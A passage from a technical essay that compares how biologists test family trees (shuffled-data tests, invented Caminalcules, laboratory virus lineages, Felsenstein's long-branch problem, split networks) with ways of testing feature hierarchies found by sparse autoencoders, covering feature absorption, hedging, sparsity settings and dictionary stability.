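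The result didn't settle much. Rohlf and Sokal questioned the design in 1980, Mickevich answered the same year with modified methods and some new results, and Rohlf and Sokal published further criticism in 1981. Rohlf and colleagues then reanalysed the data. None of these critics could confirm the advantage for cladistics. Sokal was not neutral, since he had co-founded the phenetic school, but the ranking of the methods did not hold when researchers ran the comparison differently, which counts against Mickevich's conclusion.

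Cladists expected different characters to support the same classification because all of an organism's characters came down the same line of descent. Pheneticists had expected agreement because they supposed that no large class of genes affects only one class of characters, so any big sample of characters would reflect the whole genome. In practice, perfect agreement was rare. A caterpillar and a butterfly live so differently that natural selection can change one without changing the other, and trees based on the two stages will then differ even though the stages share a single history.

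Agreement between two sets of evidence is less convincing if they share a cause. The chemists Emile Zuckerkandl and Linus Pauling wrote in 1965 that if trees from proteins matched trees from anatomy, the match would be the best single proof of large-scale evolution. In 2007 Doolittle and Bapteste replied in *Pattern pluralism and the Tree of Life hypothesis* that genes help produce anatomy, so a match between the two trees should not be surprising. They accepted that some molecular evidence is closer to independent, such as short pieces of DNA that have copied themselves into new places in primate genomes.

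### Comparison with shuffled data

Even meaningless data have a shortest tree, so Faith and Cranston (1991), in *Could a Cladogram This Short Have Arisen by Chance Alone?*, proposed comparing the real tree with trees from shuffled data. They shuffle the states of each character separately among the organisms. If three species out of ten had wings, three still have wings afterwards, but probably not the same three. Shuffling preserves how often each state occurs but removes any tendency for characters to occur together. A computer finds the shortest tree for the shuffled table, then repeats the process many times. The permutation tail probability, or PTP, is the proportion of trials in which the tree is as short as the original or shorter. By convention, a value below 0.05 is significant.

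The table of ten characters for the frog, lizard, crocodile and bird fails this test with the worst possible score, a PTP of 1. Nine of the characters are each derived in only one animal. Shuffling can only change which animal that is, so each of them still requires one change on any tree. The heart character always splits the four animals into two pairs, which requires only one change on one of the three possible trees. Every shuffled table therefore has a shortest tree of 10 changes, as the real one does.

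The tree is still correct, but one character is too little evidence to tell a correct tree from one that fits by chance. If three more characters agreed with the heart, each would have a one-in-three chance of landing on the same division after shuffling, and the PTP would fall to $(1/3)^3 \approx 0.04$.

Faith and Cranston's results on real organisms varied a lot with the choice of organisms. Among orders of mammals, the sequences of one protein, alpha hemoglobin, had no significant structure, while those of alpha crystallin, a protein in the lens of the eye, had highly significant structure. When they cut the data sets down to the same 11 groups, the result for alpha crystallin was no longer clearly stronger. Chemical characters from *Polygonum*, a genus of plants, showed significant structure until they removed the plants with identical entries. Duplicates match each other in every character,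 so they alone can make a table look structured.

Their newt data show how structure at one level of a hierarchy can hide its absence at another. Mitochondrial DNA from four species of crested newt passed the test as a whole. But when Faith and Cranston used a version of the test that assumed each species formed its own group, they found no significant structure in how the four species were related to each other. Someone who reported only the overall result could easily have presented the full family tree as significant.

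*Permutation Tests and Outgroups* (1996) objects that the standard test treats the outgroup inappropriately, which biases it towards finding structure. The paper proposes a modified test that removes the bias. A more basic limitation is that the null hypothesis, the possibility that the test tries to rule out, is easy to reject, because characters in real organisms are almost never completely unrelated to one another. Showing that they are related is worthwhile, but it does not establish that this tree, or any tree, correctly describes how they are related.

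### Invented animals

Nobody knows the true family tree of real organisms, so biologists cannot check an estimated tree against it. Joseph Camin, a biologist at the University of Kansas, got round this by drawing imaginary animals with a known ancestry. He traced each drawing from an earlier one, changing only the features he meant to change. His colleagues called the animals Caminalcules. Camin made them to study how taxonomists make judgements, and they later became a standard test for computer methods.

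Sokal (1983), in *A Phylogenetic Analysis of the Caminalcules. I. The Data Base*, published the whole collection with its true tree. The collection has 29 living species and 48 fossils, described by 106 characters, and the tree covers 19 periods of change. Camin had revealed the tree to Sokal in 1970, but Sokal restricted access to it and, by his own account, did not become closely familiar with it until 1981.

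Average linkage sorted the living species into five groups, or "genera". Its cophenetic correlation of 0.965 was the highest of any phenetic classification of these animals up to then. All five genera correspond to branches of the true tree, which is a good result for a method not designed to recover descent. But the branches began at very different times, so two genera that look equivalent in the phenogram can differ greatly in age.

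Sokal had to choose between phenograms, because those based on correlations between animals differed substantially from those based on distances, even in how they grouped the genera. He preferred the correlation version, largely because earlier work had shown it to be closer to the groups that taxonomists formed by eye. He also reported that it had a better fit. The choice is defensible, but it means human intuition helped select the supposedly objective classification.

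The Caminalcules also provided an accidental test of stability. While preparing the data, Sokal found errors and inconsistencies in the older table, and the revisions affected 33 of the 85 characters used for the living species. He then compared the old and new trees with the consensus index. It was 0.889 for phenograms from correlations, which means that 24 of the 27 groups possible with 29 species survived the revision. For phenograms from distances it was 0.815, or 22 groups. The five genera stayed the same, and all the changes were in the fine divisions within them. Both tables came from the same drawings, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated characters would be.

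The most instructive result concerns the number of changes. Let $L_{\min}$ be the number of changes if every character had moved through its states just once, with no repeats or reversals, and let $L$ be the number of changes on a given tree. Sokal used the ratio

$$H = \frac{L}{L_{\min}}$$

to measure how often evolution had repeated or undone itself. On an estimated tree from a standard cladistic program, $H$ was 1.42. On the true tree it was 2.33. The real history had gone 133% over the minimum, while the estimate put the excess at 42%.

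The estimate was rough, but Sokal expected a better search to find a shorter tree, which would widen the gap. Parsimony looks for the tree with the fewest repeats and reversals, so we should expect the tree it finds to have few. A biologist who cited that low number as evidence that repeats are rare, and that parsimony is therefore safe, would be arguing in a circle. With real animals the mistake would be hard to notice, because nobody could calculate the 2.33.

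The obvious objection to Caminalcules is that Camin made them up. He kept no written record of the character changes and never stated his rules, and the collection represents only one simulated history. Sokal responded by comparing them with 19 real zoological data sets, and found their statistics well within the normal range. This weakens the objection, but Camin may still have built in his own idea of how evolution works, like anyone drawing plausible animals.

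### Viruses with a recorded history

In 1992 David Hillis, James Bull and colleagues published a test of five methods for reconstructing family trees, using T7, a virus that infects bacteria. They grew the virus with a chemical that causes mutations and split the cultures at chosen points, so they knew the order of branching. They then tried to reconstruct the tree from the genetic data of the final lineages. All five methods, including average linkage, found the correct branching order, although they disagreed about branch lengths.

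Average linkage probably benefited from the design, because lineages that grow under the same conditions are likely to change at similar rates. Later experimenters grew T7 in a lopsided branching pattern as a different kind of test.

The conditions also differed from those in nature in other ways. Bull (2003) describes frequent bottlenecks, in which only a few viruses passed into the next culture, as part of a plan to accumulate mutations quickly. A bottleneck lets a mutation spread by luck even if it doesn't help the virus, so natural selection has less influence than usual. The experiment showed convincingly that tree-building methods can work, but not how often real lineages meet the conditions for them to work.

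### More data and the wrong tree

In *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, Felsenstein (1978) had already proved that parsimony can pick the wrong tree even for a simple evolutionary history, and that more data then makes the error more certain.

In a hypothetical tree of four species, a short central branch separates A and B from C and D. Every character has two states, and a change in either direction is equally likely. On the long branches leading to A and C, a character has probability $p$ of ending in a different state from the one it started in. On the central branch and the branches leading to B and D, it has a smaller probability $q$.

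With four species, parsimony depends only on characters that split them into two pairs. A character that groups A with B and C with D requires one change on the tree with that same grouping and two on each of the others. Three such groupings are possible, and the most parsimonious tree is the one whose grouping matches the most characters.

Take $p = 0.4$ and $q = 0.1$. The simplest way to get the correct pattern is a change on the central branch and nowhere else, which has probability

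$$q(1-q)^2(1-p)^2 = 0.1 \times 0.81 \times 0.36 \approx 0.029.$$

The simplest way to get the pattern that wrongly groups A with C is a change on both long branches and nowhere else:

$$p^2(1-q)^3 = 0.16 \times 0.729 \approx 0.117.$$

Each pattern can also arise through other combinations of changes. Adding them all up gives these totals.

| Species that share a state | Tree favoured | Probability per character |
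|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | Correct | 0.068 |
| A with C, B with D | Wrong | 0.124 |
| A with D, B with C | Wrong | 0.052 |

Felsenstein's algebra gives the general rule. The probability of the correct pattern minus that of its main rival is

$$(1-2q)\,\big[\,q(1-q) - p^2\,\big].$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, parsimony fails when $p^2$ exceeds $q(1-q)$, as in the example, where 0.16 exceeds 0.09. So much change occurs on the long branches that A and C often acquire the same state independently, and these coincidences outnumber the characters that reflect the true relationship.

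With a small sample, parsimony can still pick the correct tree by luck. Out of 100 characters, we would expect about 12 to support the wrong grouping and 7 to support the right one, and the right one would have more support roughly one time in twelve. Out of 1,000 characters, we would expect 124 and 68, and the chance of the right one having more support is less than one in ten thousand. A method is called statistically consistent if it is certain to approach the true answer as the data accumulate. Parsimony is inconsistent in this region because it approaches a false answer.

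Suppose two laboratories each study 1,000 characters that the other has never looked at. They will almost certainly get the same wrong tree. Their result is repeatable, and it also passes Whewell's test, because it comes from two separate sets of characters. It would pass Faith and Cranston's test too, because shuffling would spread the 244 or so informative characters about evenly, with roughly 81 supporting each tree, so 124 for one of them would look highly significant. Repetition protects against accidents of sampling, but not against an error that affects every sample in the same way.

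How much this should worry a cladist depends on how often such branches occur. Felsenstein left that to the reader, who could take the result as a warning or, if the conditions seemed extreme, as a partial vindication of parsimony. The problem can arise even when change is rare. If $q$ is 0.01, a $p$ of just over 0.1 is enough. Parsimony works again, however, if all the branches shrink in proportion. With $p = 0.04$ and $q = 0.01$, the ratio between long and short branches is still four to one, but $p^2$ is only 0.0016, well below the threshold of 0.0099.

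Felsenstein conceded that the model was unrealistic, because real characters rarely change independently and with the same probabilities. He still thought methods had to be tested, and wrote that "we must consider its methods guilty until proven innocent."

Felsenstein recommended maximum likelihood as one solution. For each possible tree, this method calculates the branch probabilities that would make the observed data most probable, then selects the tree that gives the data the highest probability. In the example, A and C each often differ from all three other species. A likelihood method can use this to infer that both are on long branches and give less weight to what they have in common. It converges on the right tree if its model of change is correct. Felsenstein admitted that biologists would hardly ever have a model they could fully believe, so the method replaces one uncertainty with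 another, but it makes the assumptions explicit so that other people can criticise them.

### When the method can only return a tree

Felsenstein specified the branching history of his four species, but for real organisms the branching itself is a hypothesis. Darwin took it as a fact that living things fall into groups within groups, and said this was "not arbitrary like the grouping of the stars in constellations". He then explained the pattern by common descent. Doolittle and Bapteste point out that biologists later used the same pattern as proof of descent, even though descent had been meant to explain it.

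Computers made this harder to notice, because a tree-building program given more species or more genes just produces a bigger tree. Biologists also had reasons besides the evidence for drawing trees. Kranke notes that pheneticists had other displays available, such as ordination plots, which show organisms as points in a space without sorting them into nested groups. Pheneticists often preferred trees because they could easily read a conventional classification off them, and cladists drew only trees.

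Doolittle and Bapteste accept the tree for animals but question it for prokaryotes, the single-celled organisms without a nucleus (bacteria and archaea). Prokaryotes inherit genes from their parent cell but also pick them up from unrelated lineages, a process called lateral gene transfer. The bacterium *Thermotoga maritima* probably got a quarter of its genes from archaea. A tree of its ribosomal RNA, which microbiologists often use for classification, may accurately record that molecule's history but reveal little about where much of the rest of the genome came from.

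In 1987, the microbiologist Carl Woese recognized that biologists could test whether a bacterium was a patchwork of different ancestries, because its genes should then give conflicting evolutionary trees. He thought serious conflict was unlikely. Twenty years later, Doolittle and Bapteste reported that many genes do conflict, and that many others contain too little information to show whether they agree. The genes shared throughout a major division of bacteria generally make up at most a fifth of any one genome, and those shared by nearly all prokaryotes make up about 5% or less.

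Biologists often deal with weak evidence by joining many genes end to end and building one tree from the combined sequence. The branches of that tree usually have high bootstrap values. A branch's bootstrap value is how often it reappears when a computer repeatedly resamples the characters in the data and rebuilds the tree. Doolittle and Bapteste object that joining genes raises these values even when the data are random. High values therefore do not prove that the genes shared a history. Felsenstein's example showed the same limit on repeatability.

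They illustrate the problem with a tree of the French *départements*, the country's administrative districts, based on how many common surnames each pair shares. The tree reflects French history, and one could probably recover some of its branches from geography or from what people eat. But no one would conclude that the *départements* descend from an ancestral *département*. Neighbouring districts have exchanged people for centuries, which is enough to produce nested similarities that several kinds of evidence agree on. The same could be true of bacteria that exchange genes mostly with their neighbours.

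Franklin-Hall (2010), in *Trashing Life's Tree*, describes defenders of the tree who keep a "refined" version, either by restricting it to core genes that never moved between species or by allowing some branches to rejoin. Others had complained that biologists blame lateral transfer for conflicts that have other causes. The tree of core genes may well exist, but Doolittle and Bapteste answer that it no longer serves the purpose of Darwin's tree, because most of the genes that make organisms similar or different have other histories. Their criticism of the methods seems to me more secure than the rest of their case, because whatever the true history is, a tree from a method that can produce nothing else is poor evidence that a tree exists.

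### Networks that show conflict

Doolittle and Bapteste recommend software such as SplitsTree and NeighborNet, which can draw shapes other than trees. The basic idea works for four species. Suppose that five characters separate A and B from C and D, while three others separate A and C from B and D. No tree can fit both divisions without extra changes. The distance between A and B is 3, since only the second set of characters distinguishes them, and so is the distance between C and D. A and C are 5 apart, as are B and D. The remaining two pairs differ in all eight characters. Adding up the distances for each way of pairing the four species gives

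$$d_{AB} + d_{CD} = 6, \qquad d_{AC} + d_{BD} = 10, \qquad d_{AD} + d_{BC} = 16.$$

If the distances came from a tree, the two larger sums would be equal. They aren't, and a network method can represent the conflict by replacing the central branch with a rectangle. Half the difference between the largest sum and each of the others gives the lengths of its sides:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(16 - 6) = 5, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(16 - 10) = 3.$$

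The rectangle's sides correspond to the five characters and the three. A tree-building program would keep the division with five characters and leave out the one with three. When the data fit a tree, one side has length zero and the rectangle becomes an ordinary branch, so the method can produce a tree but doesn't have to.

A rectangle shows that the characters conflict but doesn't identify the cause, which could be lateral transfer or the same change happening twice. For the expected counts from Felsenstein's example, with 1,000 characters, the calculation gives sides of 72 for the wrong grouping and 16 for the right one. The network would still favour the wrong grouping, but it would at least show that some characters conflict, which the parsimony tree does not show.

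### Counterparts in a neural network

All these tests have rough counterparts for features in a neural network, but features have no known equivalent of ancestry, so it is less clear what a correct tree would represent. Hillis and colleagues knew exactly which virus descended from which, whereas even a network trained on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy may organise its features some other way. Neural network researchers do have one great advantage, because they can retrain a network as often as they like, or change a feature and observe what happens, while taxonomists cannot rerun the evolution of reptiles.

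| Test | What biologists did | Counterpart for features |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Correlated distances between organisms with the heights at which a tree joins them | Correlate distances between decoder directions, or between firing patterns, with positions in the hierarchy |
| Stability | Corrected the characters and rebuilt the tree | Change the dictionary size, sparsity or random seed and rebuild the hierarchy |
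| Congruence | Built trees from separate sets of characters | Build hierarchies separately from firing patterns, decoder directions and the effects of interventions |
| Chance | Shuffled each character's states among the organisms | Shuffle each feature's activations among the inputs, or apply the method to an untrained network |
| Invented organisms | Drew animals with a known family tree | Train an SAE on artificial activations with a known hierarchy |
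| Laboratory lineages | Grew viruses and recorded the branching | Train a network on data with a known hierarchy and look for it in the features |
| Consistency | Worked out which tree a method approaches with unlimited data | Add more data where the hierarchy is known and check whether the errors shrink |
| Freedom from the tree | Used networks that can show conflicting groups | Allow features to have several parents or none, and compare the result with a strict tree |

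## Why do dictionary size and sparsity change the hierarchy that is found?

A stability test that varies dictionary size or sparsity is hard to interpret without knowing how those settings affect the hierarchy that is found when a real one exists. Researchers can learn this by building artificial activations with a known hierarchy. Below, a concept is something with its own direction in the activations, and a feature is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, which may or may not match a concept.

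### How a child feature silences its parent

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave feature absorption its name and worked out why training leads to it. Take a parent concept with direction $f_1$ and a child concept with direction $f_2$, both of length 1 and at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so an activation is $f_1$ when only the parent is present and $f_1 + f_2$ when both are. Now consider an SAE with two features, whose encoder and decoder directions depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

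$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2$$

$$d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ each feature matches one concept. At $\delta = 1$ the child feature has absorbed the parent completely.

When only the parent is present, the two features have strengths 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $f_1$, as it should be. When both concepts are present, the strengths are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

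$$(1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

This is also perfect, whatever the value of $\delta$. The sparsity penalty does depend on $\delta$, because the strengths now add up to $2 - \delta$. If both concepts occur together with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average total strength is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

It is lowest at $\delta = 1$, so training has a reason to silence the parent and no reason to keep it active.

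In Chanin and colleagues' artificial data, the parent concept was present on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, so $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. Absorption lowers the average total feature strength from 0.30 to 0.25, because an input with both concepts needs one active feature instead of two. The derivation slightly overstates this saving because it allows $d_2$ to grow longer, whereas many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1. The child feature then needs a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and the average still falls, but only to 0.27.

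In the experiment, an SAE with four features recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently. Making one concept depend on another caused absorption in that pair, but the SAE still recovered the other two. Some absorption occurred even when the nesting wasn't strict. When the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent feature still fired alongside the child, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.

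### Words that start with S

Spelling provides an undisputed hierarchy, since every occurrence of "short" is an occurrence of a word starting with S. Chanin and colleagues looked for this hierarchy in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using publicly available SAEs. They trained probes for the 26 first letters on the model's activations to check that the activations contained this information, then looked for SAE features that matched the probes.

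One SAE had a feature that seemed to fire fairly reliably on words starting with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. This second feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

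Chanin and colleagues then switched features off one at a time to see which ones the model needed to name the letter. For "short", the "short" feature mattered far more than any other. When they removed the part of its direction along the probe and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model used the parent concept and that the SAE had included it in the child feature.

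"A is for Absorption" found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs it tested, and more of it in larger dictionaries and at lower L0. Dictionary size matters because a letter feature can't be absorbed into a feature for "short" unless the dictionary has one. The paper's measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the parent feature doesn't activate at all and a single other feature dominates. Its thresholds were also chosen by looking at examples, and it couldn't be applied after layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to a different token.

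Activation coverage is a poor measure here because it counts any activity above zero. In the derivation above, it equals 1 for every $\delta$ below 1, even when the parent's activity is almost zero. At $\delta = 1$ it drops to 0, so the parent no longer counts as the child's parent, even though the parent concept is present on every one of the child's inputs.

### How a family direction replaces its children

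Levels can also disappear from the bottom. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear, which share a direction $v$ for fruit. Each child also has a direction $r_i$ of its own, at right angles to $v$ and to the other children's, so child $i$ is

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i.$$

The residual scale $\alpha$ is the size of the part that distinguishes one child from its siblings. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is their sum, which contains $k$ copies of $v$ and one $\alpha r_i$ for each child.

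Zhang and colleagues charge a penalty $\lambda$ for every active feature, regardless of its strength, and compare two dictionaries. A dictionary with a feature for each child reconstructs the activation exactly and costs $\lambda k$. A dictionary with only the family direction needs one active feature, but loses everything that distinguishes the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2$ for each of them. Its cost is $\alpha^2 k + \lambda$. The family direction is cheaper when

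$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With $\alpha^2 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the costs are as follows.

| Children present | Separate children | Family direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

When two fruits are mentioned together, the children stay separate, but when three are, they merge into the parent. Only the number of fruits mentioned together changes between those rows, while the concepts and the penalty stay the same. A recipe collection and a set of news stories could therefore lead to different dictionaries for the same family.

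The comparison leaves out some options. With three children present, for example, a dictionary of children could activate only two of them, each at a strength of 1.4. The error is 0.7 and the total loss is $0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3$, the same as for the family direction. The formula gives the point where one particular dictionary becomes better than another, but the best possible dictionary may change at a different point.

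Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data in 30 settings that varied family size and $\alpha^2$. In each, they computed both losses on 20,000 activations and recorded the penalty at which the family direction began to give the lower loss for at least half of the inputs with two or more children. The formula's prediction was within 6% of this penalty in every setting. Because the program compared the same two losses that define the threshold, the agreement mainly confirms that one can insert the most common value of $k$ into the formula when $k$ varies.

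Their trained TopK SAEs are a better test. The SAEs switched at about the predicted limit on active features in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, the largest size. There the SAEs kept two levels, a parent feature and features for what distinguished some of the children, whereas the formula compares dictionaries with one level.

Zhang and colleagues call this collapse absorption too, although it is nearly the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues described. In the spelling experiments, the child feature remained and the parent failed to fire, whereas in *HiPACE* the parent remains and the children are gone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the difference in an appendix, but someone who reads only that one SAE has "less absorption" than another could easily misjudge which level it preserves. Absorption is used here in Chanin's sense.

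### Too few features in the dictionary

Absorption gets worse in large dictionaries, but small ones have a different problem, called feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that if a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated concepts, the feature for that concept takes on some of the other one's direction.

The simplest case is an SAE with one feature and the same nested pair as before. Suppose the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%. A feature that points exactly along the parent misses the child whenever it occurs, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the feature towards the child makes the reconstruction a little worse when the parent is alone and better when both are present. The best direction is roughly

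$$0.96\, f_1 + 0.29\, f_2,$$

which brings the error down to 0.07. In this case a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted feature fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one.

Hedging requires only that two concepts be correlated, not that one be nested in the other. If they tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative component of the other.

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary and continuing training. If an old feature had included the direction of a concept with no feature of its own, further training should remove that direction from the old feature once the concept has one. They measured how far the old features moved along the new features' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer,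 but was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

In one SAE they added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets and several other kinds of file. A researcher comparing the dictionaries before and after would correctly identify a parent and a new child, but the parent's direction would also have changed.

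Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries inside a larger one, reduce absorption but bring back hedging in the small ones. Absorption makes a feature's encoder and decoder directions disagree, while hedging tilts both in the same way. Zhang and colleagues rule out hedging in a real model because the two directions agree, but hedging would produce that agreement.

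### Too few or too many active features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found a similar problem when the dictionary is large enough but L0 is too low. Suppose every concept has its own feature, and an input contains more concepts than the SAE may activate. Some concept $j$ then goes unrepresented while the feature for another concept $i$ fires. If we tilt feature $i$ towards concept $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the average error changes by about

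$$-2\varepsilon \, P \, \mathbb{E}[m_i m_j],$$

where $P$ is the probability of such inputs and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the strengths of the two concepts on them. The harm on all other inputs is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum of the error, and training moves away from it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated this using five artificial concepts, with an average of two present at a time. Four of the concepts were correlated with the fifth but not with each other. The researchers initialized an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8 instead of 2. After training, the decoder directions for those four concepts all contained some of the fifth, which made them resemble one another. The slightly low L0 had made the four look like siblings under a shared parent, even though none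 of them implied the fifth.

With 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every concept when its L0 was set to 11. When L0 was set to 18, many features were still right, but at 5 every feature was affected. Yet the faulty dictionary learned at 5 had a much lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary held to the same L0, 2.73 against 4.88. Researchers often choose between SAEs by comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity, which in this case would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Parsimony had a similar problem with the Caminalcules, where the estimated tree needed fewer changes than the true one.

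Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether a single number applies to every concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring the average overlap between decoder directions, because mixing makes features more alike. In the artificial data, the overlap was smallest at the true L0. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this measure gave an L0 of about 200 to 250, whereas most public SAEs they checked were below 100. They recommend using it alongside other signals, because the minimum is sometimes so broad that many settings look equally good.

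The best sparsity may well depend on the concept. In the spelling experiments, the features for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the early layers of the same model and 50 to 100 in the later ones, and results differed from letter to letter. The two studies used different SAEs and scored them differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

The best sparsity also depends on dictionary size. For a dictionary with room for only 25 of the 50 artificial concepts, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11. If a researcher trains a small and a large dictionary with the same $k$, one of them may therefore be further from its best sparsity. Differences between their hierarchies could then come from either the dictionary size or the poorly matched sparsity.

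### What an ideal dictionary would contain

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) argues that many of these problems follow from the training objective itself, not from poor optimisation. Dorrell derives conditions that the best dictionary must satisfy under a penalty on total strength, without assuming anything about where the activations came from.

For a pair of features, the condition uses a scaled strength for the second feature, which is its strength on each input minus its average strength, divided by the absolute value of the lowest such difference. If the two decoder directions form an angle $\theta$, then $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of scaled strengths that the second feature takes when the first is off.

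Suppose the first feature is food and the second is hash browns, which never fires without food. When food is off, hash browns is always at zero, its lowest strength, so the only value in the range is $-1$. The condition becomes $-\cos\theta = -1$, so the two directions must be identical. A parent and a strictly nested child with different directions therefore can't both be in an optimal dictionary. Splitting the parent into separate children avoids the problem, and so does absorption, because in both cases no feature depends on another being active.

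A few exceptions are enough to satisfy the condition. If the hash browns feature fires at strength 1 on one input in a thousand, its average is 0.001. A single occurrence without food then contributes $0.999 / 0.001 = 999$, and any angle is allowed. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so absorption may still occur in a pair that meets it. In Chanin's artificial data, partial absorption occurred even with exceptions 5% of the time.

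Dorrell checked an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on the kind of web text used to train the SAE. Among about 3,700 active features, no pair violated the condition. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and these tended to look like hierarchies. On French text, for example, a feature that normally responds to French loan words in English fired so widely that it was active every time a certain grammatical feature was. Measured by activation coverage, it would be a perfect parent of that grammatical feature, but only because the researcher had chosen unusual text.

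The theory also predicts that splitting has no natural end. With unlimited features, representing an activation such as $f_1 + f_2$ with one feature in its direction incurs a penalty of 1.41, while using two features incurs a total of 2. The best dictionary then has a feature for every distinct direction in the data. This is close to the useless dictionary that Gao and colleagues described for $k = 1$, and it makes the microscope comparison doubtful for SAEs with this penalty, since the highest magnification would show only individual inputs. Peng and colleagues' theory, which makes different assumptions, predicts that lost parents return in large enough dictionaries. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is probably not evidence against hierarchies in networks, because the method would split a hierarchy even if the network had one.

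### What training actually finds

Trained SAEs may not reach the best dictionary. Plascencia (2026) set out to map which kind of dictionary training produces at each combination of nesting, penalty and dictionary size in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The experiment comes from a research agenda by Lionel Levine, which includes a proof that the best dictionary for two nested concepts is the absorbed pair, with one feature for the parent and one for the parent and child combined.

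Plascencia used 256 concepts in 64 dimensions and trained 200 SAEs in ten settings, then another 3,300 with a faster procedure across the full grid of 165 settings. None recovered all the concepts, and none contained a feature that met the definition of a merged pair. A third of the 3,300 had only 128 features, so they could not have recovered all 256 concepts. The first 200 SAEs had nearly perfect reconstruction, but the closest feature to a typical concept had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

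The result is a reason not to treat predictions about ideal dictionaries as descriptions of trained ones, but it is weaker evidence about hierarchy. In the setting without nesting, a typical input contained about 8 concepts but activated about 120 features, although that count includes extremely weak activity. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's account, an SAE that far from the right sparsity should do badly with or without a hierarchy. TopK SAEs limited to about eight active features would be a fairer test. Increasing the nesting had little effect, but nested children were also 32 times rarer than other concepts, so the experiment can't separate the effects of nesting and rarity.

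### What a change in the hierarchy can show

Suppose a network has a direction $f$ for food and a direction $h$ for hash browns, the two are at right angles, and $h$ is never present without $f$. The table shows what two of the methods for finding hierarchies would report in three of the situations above. The last column gives the cosine from Park's test, which should be near zero for a true parent and child.

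| Situation | Food feature | Hash browns feature | Activation coverage | Cosine of food with (hash browns minus food) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per concept | $f$ | $h$ | 1 | −0.71 |
| Full absorption | $f$, but silent on hash browns | $f + h$ | 0 | 0 |
| Room for one feature | mostly $f$, with some $h$ | none | no pair to test | no pair to test |

The network is identical in all three rows, but coverage finds the hierarchy only in the first, and Park's test, applied to these decoder directions, finds it only in the second. In the third row, there is nothing for either method to find.

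If a hierarchy changes with the dictionary size or L0, that is only weak evidence that the network has none, because a real hierarchy would often change too. The particular links that appear at some settings and not others are still artifacts by the working definition, and are too unreliable for steering or auditing. Instability isn't evidence for a hierarchy either, since a low L0 can make a family out of concepts that are merely correlated.

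The way a link disappears can indicate whether absorption is responsible. If it is, the parent should stop activating on the child's inputs, the child's decoder direction should contain the parent's, and removing that component should change the model's behavior. Chanin and colleagues confirmed all three for "short". They suggest that researchers might use the mismatch between encoder and decoder to recover hidden hierarchies, though they note that such mismatches can have other causes.

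## What stays the same when dictionary size, random seed or training data change?

If features appear in one dictionary but not the next, the links between them can't be stable either. In 2025, two papers reported so much change between dictionaries that no single dictionary could be treated as the list of the model's features. In October 2026, Peng and colleagues replied that many features persist, and that the changes look like what we would see if the network had a fixed set of features and each SAE found only some of them.

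### Larger and smaller dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. In an atomic set, no feature breaks down into others. The paper tests whether SAE dictionaries are complete and atomic.

The test for completeness added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature captured something the smaller SAE had missed. If it rose, the smaller SAE already had that information and was now counting it twice. Testing every combination wasn't possible, so these results were used to set a shortcut. A feature counted as "novel" if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary.

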